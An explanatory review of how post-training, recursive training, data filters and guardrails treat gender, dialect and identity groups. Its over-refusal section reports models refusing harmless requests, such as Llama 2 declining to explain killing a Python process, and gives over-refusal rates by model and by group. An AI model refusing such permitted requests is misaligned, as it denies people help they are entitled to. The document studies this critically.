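These results seem to contradict Yahia and colleagues, who found that overall bias changes little after its early rise in pretraining and therefore recommend tackling it during pretraining. But their main tests compare ready-made sentences, like the pair about lazy and diligent people in Italy. Both sentences are about Italy, so the test measures what the model associates with a given subject, while Gadhia and colleagues measured whom the model writes about when it has to choose.

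Even a sentence test that did involve choosing a gender could miss a general shift toward women. Suppose half the sentence pairs are about nurses and half about carpenters, and the stereotyped sentence uses "she" for the nurse and "he" for the carpenter. If post-training makes "she" more likely everywhere, the model will choose the stereotype more often for nurses and less often for carpenters. The overall score may not change, although the model now writes about more women.

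Yahia and colleagues also used activation patching to examine the insides of three small models. They added random noise to the model's representation of the subject (such as "Italy"), which disrupted the preference for one sentence over the other. They then restored the model's original internal values one place at a time and recorded where this brought the preference back. The same places mattered before and after post-training. Values copied from the pretrained version into the tuned one, or the other way round, brought the preference back about as well as the model's own.

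The strength of the preferences did change somewhat. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. So post-training left the learned associations largely in place, which fits the persistent gap between secretaries and carpenters in OLMo 3, although the two research groups studied different generations of OLMo. Running both kinds of test on the same copies of the models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tests.

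### Default collapse and lost steerability

A narrow default is less of a problem if users can override it. For example, a model that always makes its chief executives male might still write about a woman when asked. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, where the model rarely expresses alternatives unless prompted, from steerability loss, where it no longer adopts another perspective even when told to.

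They tested both with CDEval, a set of everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained 12 copies each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, one toward each side of six such value dimensions. They held back all the questions about work and family from training to test whether its effects carried over to new topics.

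With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the held-back questions well before they had gone through the training data once, even when the original model had leaned the other way. With more training, they also became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the opposite side. Preference tuning, which the researchers tested on two of the models, had the same two effects, and both were stronger when the pull toward the starting model was weaker.

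The researchers then asked the models which option matched a given value, without asking them to adopt it. In most cases where steering had failed, the models also chose the wrong option here, so outright refusal accounts for only a small share of the failures. The researchers then trained the final Llama-3.1 copies on correct answers to such recognition questions. Steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, while the default mostly stayed the same. The recognition and steering questions are worded similarly, so some of the recovery may come from practice with the format.

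The multiple-choice results may overstate the loss. Some copies that could no longer choose the opposite option could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability also declined with further training. Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained each copy toward one side, whereas commercial post-training usually combines many aims. The experiment shows that one-sided training can narrow a model's range, but it doesn't measure how much range any commercial model has lost.

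### Can further fine-tuning restore variety?

Evidence from less artificial settings is mixed. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Xie and colleagues in which 15 language models answered seven surveys as simulated respondents, and their answers varied less than real people's. They also cite *Where Does Output Diversity Collapse in Post-Training?* (2026), which found that some families of models lose the most variety in supervised fine-tuning and others in preference tuning. But the narratives that OLMo 3 wrote about men became more varied after post-training.

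Skobelev and colleagues argue that the loss of variety is not inherent to language models and that enough fine-tuning on human answers restores it. They measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical, and divide the model's figure by the human one, so a ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's. If people split 60/40 between two answers, the chance that two people's answers match is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. For a model that splits 98/2, the chance is 0.96, so the ratio is about 1.85.

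Researchers asked four models to answer questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples of real answers, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Smaller amounts of data could move a model further from the human level, though. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to that level, but its ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before falling again.

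The researchers repeated the test with solutions to programming problems, using a measure of how similar two programs are. Two models began with more variety than human programmers and two with less, and fine-tuning moved all four toward the human level. The researchers also proved that the difference between the model's and the humans' chance of agreement can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Fine-tuning on enough human answers shrinks that divergence, so the model's variety must approach the human level.

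This is good evidence that a developer with a few thousand answers from the right population can restore variety. It is consistent with the formula for preference tuning. Skobelev and colleagues note that the narrowing effects of preference tuning persist when developers collect more preference data. More judges make the estimate of p more exact but don't change the formula's exponent.

Restoring variety also doesn't guarantee that the right groups appear. A model that describes 60% women and 40% men is as likely to repeat itself as one that describes 40% women and 60% men. If the target is 40% women, both have a ratio of 1, even though the first model wrongly makes women the majority.

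### When models learn from generated text

As generated text makes up more of the web, developers who collect web data will train new models partly on the output of old ones. Most research on this has studied model collapse, in which repeated training on generated data gradually eliminates rare content. Suppose a model gives a group a probability of 1%, and a developer samples 100 people from it to train the next model. There is a 37% chance that none of them belongs to the group, in which case a model trained only on that sample would have no basis for generating its members.

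Sampling settings can increase the majority's share with each new model. If a model describes 70% of lawyers as men and the developer samples at a temperature of 0.9, the share of men rises to about 72%. If each new model learns the previous share exactly and the developer samples from it in the same way, the share reaches about 81% by the fifth round.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether such training also increases bias. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies split equally among 28 professions. The trained model then wrote new biographies, which became the training data for the next round, and so on for five rounds.

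The model produced the new biographies in one of two ways. In the seeded version, it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so on average about half of each text was generated. In the few-shot version, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three real examples. The researchers also varied which model they trained in each round. Recursive training continued with the same model, while iterative training started again from a fresh copy, so only the data carried over.

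After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between the person's actual profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession c, the gap is the model's accuracy on men minus its accuracy on women. The overall figure is

gap = √(average of gap_c² over the 28 professions)

Squaring stops opposite gaps from cancelling out. If the model is 10 points more accurate for men in one profession and 10 points more accurate for women in another, the overall gap for those two is 10 points, not 0. The table gives this gap in percentage points. The last column shows a control in which the model kept training on the human biographies.

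| Round after the first human training | Recursive, seeded | Recursive, few-shot | Iterative, seeded | Iterative, few-shot | Human text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 17.51 | 16.39 | 12.57 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 17.40 | 16.44 | 11.31 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 14.15 | 18.15 | 12.44 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 18.34 | 19.66 | 12.57 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 13.45 | 17.92 | 18.90 | – |

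The gap was larger than at the start in every round of training on generated text, and smaller in every round of the control. This is good evidence that the generated text, rather than repeated training itself, caused the increase. In the recursive, seeded version, the gap grew in 20 of the 28 professions. For nurses, the model's advantage in recognising women rose from 9 to 43 points. For professors, its advantage in recognising men rose from 22 to 31 points. For rappers, however, the gap shrank from 15 points to 5.

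Proskurina and colleagues conclude that starting from a fresh copy each time partly reduces the problem. Their results support this for the seeded version, where the highest gap was 18.34 with fresh copies and 20.37 without. In the few-shot version, the highest gap was larger with fresh copies (19.66) than without (18.82).

They also conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. The first round supports this. In the recursive, seeded version, the gap rose by 2.7 points while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 42.1% to 42.0%. By round five, MMLU accuracy had fallen to 32.1%, but it also fell to 34.6% in the control, so most of that loss probably comes from training only on biographies.

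The model got better at predicting its training text throughout, but this is a poor sign of its quality, because each round's text came largely from the model itself and may have become easier to predict. A developer watching only that measure could be wrongly reassured.

In the recursive, few-shot version, the gap returned almost to its starting level, but this may be because the model had become worse for everyone. Its MMLU accuracy had fallen to 24.6%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions, and its accuracy at identifying professions had dropped from 80% to 72%.

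Other measures of bias gave conflicting results. A score for how differently the model treats gendered statements doubled in the recursive, seeded version, from 0.509 to 1.020. But the share of stereotyped choices on the gender part of CrowS-Pairs rose from 57.8% to 61.3% in the first round, then fell to 55.6% by the end.

A much larger model might respond differently, and real training data contains both human and generated text. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier research in which keeping enough human data prevented or weakened model collapse. They used only one seed length in their bias experiments, so it is unclear how much human text would keep the gender gap from growing.

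## How do content filters and refusals treat different groups?

Data filters, refusals and guardrails have to separate harmful from harmless content, and each can make more mistakes about some groups than others.

### Why filters remove harmless text

The simplest filter, a blocklist, removes any page that contains a forbidden word. A list that includes "sex" removes pornography, but also advice on sexual health and court rulings on sex discrimination. A group loses the most pages when its name is on the list or when its members often use a listed word harmlessly, such as a slur they have reclaimed.

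A classifier weighs many clues instead. It learns from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Suppose 30% of the training comments that contain the word "gay" are abusive, compared with 5% of comments that mention no group (invented figures). Suppose also that "damn" is five times as common in abusive comments as in harmless ones. If the clues are independent, "damn" multiplies the odds of abuse by five:

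no group mentioned: (5 / 95) × 5 = 0.26, or a 21% chance of abuse

"gay" mentioned: (30 / 70) × 5 = 2.14, or a 68% chance of abuse

According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), early versions of Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring the toxicity of comments, gave higher scores to comments with words such as "Black", "Muslim" or "gay" because those words so often appeared in abuse in the training data. With scores like these, a filter that removes everything above 50% might keep "a damn good film" but remove "a damn good gay film".

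The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a filter removes. The table gives an invented example for two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that mention the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful pages | 100 | 300 |
| Harmful pages removed | 90 (90%) | 270 (90%) |
| Harmless pages | 900 | 700 |
| Harmless pages removed (false positives) | 45 (5%) | 140 (20%) |
| All pages removed | 135 (13.5%) | 410 (41%) |
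| Share of removed pages that were harmless | 33% | 34% |

The filter catches the same share of harmful pages for both groups, but its false-positive rate is four times as high for group B. The last two rows don't show this difference clearly. The overall removal rate is higher for group B partly because more of its pages are harmful. Even a perfect filter would remove 30% of group B's pages and 10% of group A's. The share of removed pages that were harmless is almost the same for both groups. Many audits report only figures like these because calculating a false-positive rate requires someone to judge which pages are harmless.

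### Why developers accept some false positives

The developer sets the probability of harm above which the filter removes a page. If missing a harmful page does nine times as much damage as losing a harmless one, it makes sense to remove any page with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. A comment that mentions no group and contains no other warning sign has a 5% chance of being abusive, so it stays in. For a comment with the word "gay", the estimate starts at 30%, so the filter removes the comment unless other words bring the estimate down to 10% or less.

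OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains why the company strictly filtered the image generator's training data. Without a filter, the model would learn to produce graphic violence and sexual images on request, and might produce them for innocent prompts too. OpenAI removed about 5% of the dataset, although most of the removed pictures broke none of its rules. It reasoned that teaching a model more later is easier than making it forget something it has learned.

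Filters can also help the groups whose harmless pages they wrongly remove. In the invented example, the filter removes 270 harmful pages about group B and 90 about group A. If those pages are abuse, group B benefits more from the filter than group A does, but it also loses more harmless pages.

A better classifier can reduce both false positives and missed images, so the trade-off between them isn't fixed. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a classifier that checks finished pictures for sexual content. After the company cleaned up its training labels and made other improvements, the false-positive rate on one test fell from 22.3% to 10.4%, while the share of sexual images it caught hardly changed (88.9% to 88.1%). On pictures from an early trial, that share rose from 73.5% to 93.9%. OpenAI did not give separate error rates for pictures of women and men, so it is unclear whether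 accuracy improved equally for both.

### How DALL·E 2's filters removed women

To test DALL·E 2's training-data filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image model, GLIDE, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on all the data produced more images of men than women, while the one trained on filtered data produced almost only men. OpenAI suggested two possible causes: pictures of women in the dataset may more often be sexualised, and the classifiers used for filtering may themselves have been biased.

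The captions supported this explanation. Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. But that difference is too small to explain the change in the pictures of chief executives. If women made up 20% of the chief executives in the data and the filters removed pictures at those rates, their share would fall only to 18.6%. Either the filters removed female executives at a much higher rate than women in general, or something else in the model exaggerated the change. OpenAI published no counts for this prompt, so it is hard to tell which.

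To correct this, the company gave more weight to the kinds of pictures that the filters had disproportionately removed. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 75% of the dogs but 50% of the cats. Dogs then make up a third of what is left. Counting each remaining dog twice during training restores the balance.

Real pictures don't come in such neat categories, so OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. Each picture's weight was

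weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The classifier had to be fairly crude, because a very accurate one might have learned the filters' exact rules instead of recognising the broad categories that had become rarer.

With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values, and the retrained model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. The weighting worked well for the company's purpose, but it only undoes the filters' own effect, and the unfiltered model also drew mostly male chief executives. It also can't restore the variety of the lost pictures, since it only makes the remaining ones count more.

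For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. It reported that this gave it more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. By then the company had other safeguards, including refusals, blocklists, and classifiers for prompts and finished pictures.

### A blocklist and African American English

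The best-known study of a text filter, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), examined C4, a web collection used to train language models such as T5. C4's creators had removed every page that contained a word from a list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" terms, originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared C4 with a version that had gone through every filter except this one.

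The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or about 8%, but those pages held 21% of the text. On average, a removed page was more than three times as long as one that stayed. One likely reason is that a long page has more chances to contain a forbidden word.

Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 removed pages by topic. Only 31% were in largely sexual groups, while others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Among 22 kinds of identity terms, those for sexual orientation were most strongly associated with removal. The researchers then read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

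They also estimated the dialect of texts with a program that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and US census data.

| Dialect, as the program classified it | Pages removed by the list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

These are removal rates, like the 41% and 13.5% in the invented example, so they don't show how many of the removed pages were harmless. The dialect labels are also unreliable. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of African American English read 1,054 C4 texts that the same program had assigned to that dialect. At every level of the program's confidence, the readers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts, and at the highest level they found them in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of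 search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

The 42% therefore applies to pages that the program associates with African American English, and the rate for pages actually written in the dialect could be higher or lower. The direction of the effect is better supported, because Deas and colleagues also searched the collection for 17 grammatical features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and found that the blocklist made all of them rarer. The blocklist also changed which features were most common, so it may have affected some regions or social classes more than others.

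Deas and colleagues found a similar pattern beyond C4 when they examined 12 open training collections and tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters. Most filters were more likely to keep White mainstream English than African American English, especially in social media posts and song lyrics. RedPajama-v2, which has little filtering, had the highest share of pages in African American English, at 0.18%. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text, the share was 0.0009%.

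Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers stop using blocklists on web data. That would keep more text in African American English, but the text may not represent the dialect's speakers well. Three readers judged more than a quarter of the C4 texts in the dialect inappropriate for a model to generate, though they seldom agreed on which ones (kappa = 0.188). Some texts were rap lyrics, which differ from everyday speech, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

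### Detoxification and dialect

Developers can also make a model less toxic without removing data. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The first trains the model further on harmless text. The second uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal values as it generates text. The third combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model. The fourth generates ten answers and keeps the one that a classifier rates least toxic.

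All four methods reduced toxicity. To find out what else the methods changed, Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicts no better than if it were picking among 20 equally likely words each time. They used harmless tweets in White-aligned English and versions of the same tweets in African American English, so only the dialect differed. A third set of harmless tweets mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

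With the method that adjusts internal values, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. With the method that adds a smaller model, it was almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting.

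Crowdworkers compared how detoxified versions of GPT-2 and the original model continued 100 half-finished tweets. The detoxified versions did worse on tweets in African American English, especially at staying on topic.

Xu and colleagues trace this to the labelled comments that all four methods learned from. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake harmless sentences for toxic ones. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so the names of minority groups appear in toxic comments even when every label is correct. Better annotators would fix only the mistaken labels. The matched tweets are strong evidence that detoxification hurt one dialect more than the other. But some of the loss may have occurred because the methods learned from website comments, which may resemble White-aligned tweets more than tweets in African American English.

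### Which identities do current filters flag?

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran filters and guardrails on the same text, about 103,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, split into sentences. They tested a list of slurs, the list of sexual terms that C4's creators used, and two classifiers, HateBERT and one from the Dolma dataset. They also tested three guardrails: Llama-Guard from Meta, MD-Judge from academic researchers, and Qwen3Guard from Alibaba.

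Between them, the four filters flagged 72,659 sentences. In those sentences, the researchers identified mentions of gender and nationality, partly by looking up named people in the database Wikidata. The table shows how often four of the systems flagged these sentences.

| Sentences that mention | Sexual word list | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
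| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Non-binary people | 66.9% | 18.9% | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

All four guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Stranisci and colleagues' conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups is too broad, because Llama-Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people less often than mentions of men. The slur list also flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people (3.5% compared with 5.7%), and the two classifiers flagged both groups at about the same rate. The Dolma classifier flagged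 only 8.1% of sentences for Central America.

Another limitation is that the percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged. Suppose at least one filter flags 100 of 1,000 sentences that mention transgender people and 300 of 1,000 that mention cisgender people. If the sexual word list accounts for 76.8% and 48.5% of these, it flags 77 sentences about transgender people and 146 about cisgender people. The list would flag sentences about transgender people less often, even though the percentages in the table were the same. The audit shows that when a filter flags a sentence about a transgender person, the sexual word list is unusually likely to be involved and the guardrails are unusually likely to agree. It doesn't establish how often these systems flag harmless sentences about each group.

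The figures for Central America may be so extreme because of the kind of pages in the sample. If most of the sentences came from sexual advertisements, for example, both a list of sexual terms and a good guardrail would flag nearly all of them.

### Do filters, guardrails and people agree?

The guardrails often disagreed. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.604, but Llama-Guard's kappa was only 0.340 with MD-Judge and 0.301 with Qwen3Guard. The differences partly reflect what each developer counts as harm. Among sentences that none of the filters had flagged, 69% of Llama-Guard's harm labels concerned privacy or intellectual property, while 75% of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and the representation of groups.

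The sexual word list agreed moderately well with two of the guardrails, with a kappa of about 0.5 for each. Their decisions often matched the list's, even though a guardrail can take the whole sentence into account and the list ignores context. Where they match, a filter can remove sentences about a group from the training data, and a guardrail can then block similar sentences in the output.

Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information. The Dolma classifier, for example, had flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts. Other reasons were that a sentence expressed a political view or made a group visible.

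These percentages probably overstate how often the systems are wrong. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and those are harder to judge than typical ones. The students agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.46), and some of their judgements are hard to reconcile. They wanted to remove one escort advertisement because it treated women as objects, but keep another because removing it might make sex workers less visible. The result is still useful evidence that people who consider the harm removal can do would keep much of what these systems flag. But it corresponds to the last row of the invented example, which can be the same for two groups even when their false-positive rates are very different.

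### Over-refusal

A tuned model can make the same kind of mistake when it answers users. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives an example from Llama 2. When asked "How do I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program, the model replied that it couldn't help harm any living being.

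Al Hasan and Biswas gave 21 openly available models prompts from four test sets, and used two of the larger ones to sort all the answers into refusals, safe answers and harmful answers. They calculated two rates:

over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)

harmful compliance rate = P(harmful answer | harmful prompt)

The table shows both for four models on OR-Bench, a set of mostly harmless prompts that look risky.

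| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all the models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused far more harmless prompts than the others in the table and still gave many harmful answers, while Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both. So developers can sometimes prevent harmful answers without causing many false refusals.

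Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that refusal behaviour is stable within a family of models, but their figures for Llama don't fit this well. On OR-Bench, over-refusal was 10.4% for Llama-2-7B and 11.1% for Llama-3-8B, but 3.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.3% for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Most of the 21 models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to large commercial systems.

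### Comparing refusals between groups

Al Hasan and Biswas compared groups using ToxiGen, a set of roughly 250,000 machine-written prompts about 13 groups. Half of the prompts are toxic. Comparing refusal rates alone could mislead, because a group with more toxic prompts will get more refusals even from a model that treats every group alike.

For example, suppose a model refuses 70% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they concern. If 60% of the prompts about group A are toxic, it refuses 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46% of them. If 40% of the prompts about group B are toxic, it refuses 34%. The adjustment calculates what each group's rate would be with the same mix of prompts as the whole test set:

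adjusted rate = P(toxic) × (refusal rate on toxic prompts about the group) + P(harmless) × (refusal rate on harmless prompts about the group)

With half the prompts toxic, both groups get 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%, and the 12-point gap disappears.

In the real data, the adjustment had little effect. The largest change in the breakdown by group was 1.16 percentage points, for Llama-3-8B and prompts about physical disability. Al Hasan and Biswas mistakenly label a positive difference between the raw and adjusted rates "over-protection". The difference measures only the effect of the mix of prompts. In the example, group A's difference is 46 − 40 = 6 points, although the model treats both groups identically.

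The refusal rate on harmless prompts is a better measure of over-refusal by group because it doesn't depend on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% of harmless prompts overall. In one example, the writer called Judaism their heritage and said they were proud to be Jewish, and Llama-3-8B declined to respond because the answer might seem discriminatory.

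These differences are probably not due to chance, since ToxiGen has thousands of harmless prompts about each group. They also don't depend much on which model sorted the answers, because the two sorting models agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal rates. But the prompts about different groups also differ in content. If the harmless prompts about Jewish people mention persecution more often, for instance, that could also cause refusals. Testing prompts that differ only in the group's name would show how much of the difference comes from the name itself.

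A group can also be harmed if a model refuses hateful requests about it less reliably than those about other groups. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) includes a test for unequal refusals. Adultification is the tendency to see Black girls as older and less innocent than their peers. Castleman and Korolova sent four image generators inappropriate requests about girls that were identical except for the girl's race. Only Meta's generator refused any. It refused requests about Black girls less often than those about White or Asian girls, but the difference was not statistically significant.

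The sample was too small to settle the question. The researchers sent some requests only 15 times because they risked losing access to the system. With 15 requests per group, even 15 refusals for one group and 11 for another would not be a statistically significant difference by the usual standard, so the test could easily have missed a serious disparity.

Castleman and Korolova's experiments with text show that a refusal can also hide a bias without removing it. Language models often decline to say whether a Black or a White girl deserves the harsher punishment. The researchers instead asked them to invent profiles of two misbehaving students, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically White name, and to give one a suspension and the other a detention. The models complied, and GPT-4o suspended the girl with the typically Black name in about 58% of cases.

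## Can badly designed restrictions lead to hate speech?

In July 2025, badly written instructions led Grok, a public chatbot, to post antisemitic messages. A restriction may also fail less dramatically, by protecting some groups less than others, suppressing only open racism, or stopping a model from learning or reporting what hate speech looks like. There is solid evidence for some of these faults, but much less that too much caution makes a model hateful.

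### Unequal protection

Selective refusal means declining a harmful request about one group but fulfilling the same request about another. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) tested for it with 800 requests for hateful or demeaning text, drawn from a largely machine-written dataset. They inserted the names of 41 groups into each request, one at a time, and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one example, a model declined to write stereotypes about Mexicans but listed some about French people.

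| | Highest refusal rate | Lowest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French people |
| Gender | Transgender men, transgender women | Men, women |
| Religion | Jews | Taoists |

Requests targeting Muslims also had one of the two highest refusal rates among religions in every model. All the models complied most often when the request targeted heterosexual people. GPT-4o was the one exception to the general pattern, with no significant differences by gender.

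With thousands of responses, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Cramér's V, which one can calculate from the study's chi-square statistics, gives a better idea of size:

V = √[ χ² / (2 × number of responses) ]

The 2 is one less than the number of response types, which were refusal, compliance, and partial refusal (fulfilling the request but adding a disclaimer). V is 0 if every group gets the same mix of responses and 1 if the group completely determines the response. For gender, V is about 0.33 in Llama and 0.04 in GPT-4o, and for nationality it is about 0.23 in Llama and 0.17 in GPT-4o. So the target group clearly matters in most cases, but the request itself and chance matter more.

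The models mostly gave more protection to groups that face more prejudice. Khorramrouz and Levy regard this as a new bias, in which guardrails leave dominant groups exposed. A developer might reasonably worry more about antisemitic text than about insults to Canadians, but that doesn't justify letting a model write the insults.

The models may be reacting to particular words more than to what the user wants. When the researchers added a transgender identity to a nationality or religion that was rarely refused on its own, the refusal rate often rose substantially. Al Hasan and Biswas's results also fit this explanation, since Llama-3.1-8B refused harmless prompts about Jewish people more often than average.

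The rankings by refusal rate are fairly reliable. Two people checked 500 of the automatic labels, and on refusals the labels scored about 98 out of 100 on F1, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. The score was only about 55 on partial refusals and full compliance, so the counts of how often each group became the target of a text without a disclaimer are less reliable. The study also didn't measure how vicious the texts were.

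The researchers also didn't compare the models with unrestricted versions, so the study shows that the restrictions protect groups unequally, but not that they increase hate speech. Suppose an unrestricted model fulfils 100 hateful requests about group A and 100 about group B, while a restricted one refuses 95 of those about A and 80 of those about B. The number of hateful texts falls from 200 to 25, and 20 of those 25 target group B. The restriction protects group B less, but it didn't cause those 20 texts.

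### Prejudice that survives training against open racism

A model can learn to avoid racist statements and still judge people by how they write. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested this with pairs of tweets that had the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard English, and with unpaired tweets. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The prompts containing the tweets never mentioned race. The researchers measured which adjectives each model associated with the writer, then which it associated with African Americans when the prompt named the group explicitly.

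Researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the adjectives most strongly associated with African Americans were all positive, such as "brilliant", while those most strongly associated with writers of African American English were all negative, such as "lazy". In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a short text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

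Hofmann and colleagues tested what human feedback changes by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They rated the top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Adjectives associated with | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, mentioned by name | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Writers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback worsens the discrepancy between open and hidden stereotypes. The gap did widen, from 1.37 to 2.08 points, because the open stereotypes improved while the hidden ones didn't change significantly.

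Hofmann and colleagues suggest that human feedback does not reduce the dialect prejudice because common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach equal treatment of dialects. The reward models used to score text in preference tuning may even add to the problem. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that these models often gave lower scores to texts in African American English than to matching texts in White mainstream English. The models also predicted human preferences about 4% less accurately for the African American English texts.

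In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that post-training increases hidden bias. They gave Llama 3 70B two kinds of prompt, before and after post-training. One asked whether it agreed that "black" goes with negative words, guilt or weapons. The other asked it to assign "black" and "white" to such words. An unbiased model would score 0% on the first and 50% on the second.

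| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the association | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Makes the association itself | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the increase to the double meaning of "black". After post-training, the model tends to treat the word as a colour unless the prompt is clearly about race, so it doesn't apply whatever it has learned about avoiding racism. When they replaced the internal values for "black" and "white" in a smaller Llama 3 model with values taken from a prompt about race, the biased share fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, which supports their explanation.

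But the explanation also weakens the main result. If the model takes "black" to mean a colour, pairing it with "revolver" may have little to do with Black people. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the share of biased answers after post-training was 38.5%, so the tuned model paired the negative words with White names more often than with Black names. The experiment shows that post-training can affect clear and ambiguous prompts in opposite ways, but it is weak evidence that post-training makes models more prejudiced against people.

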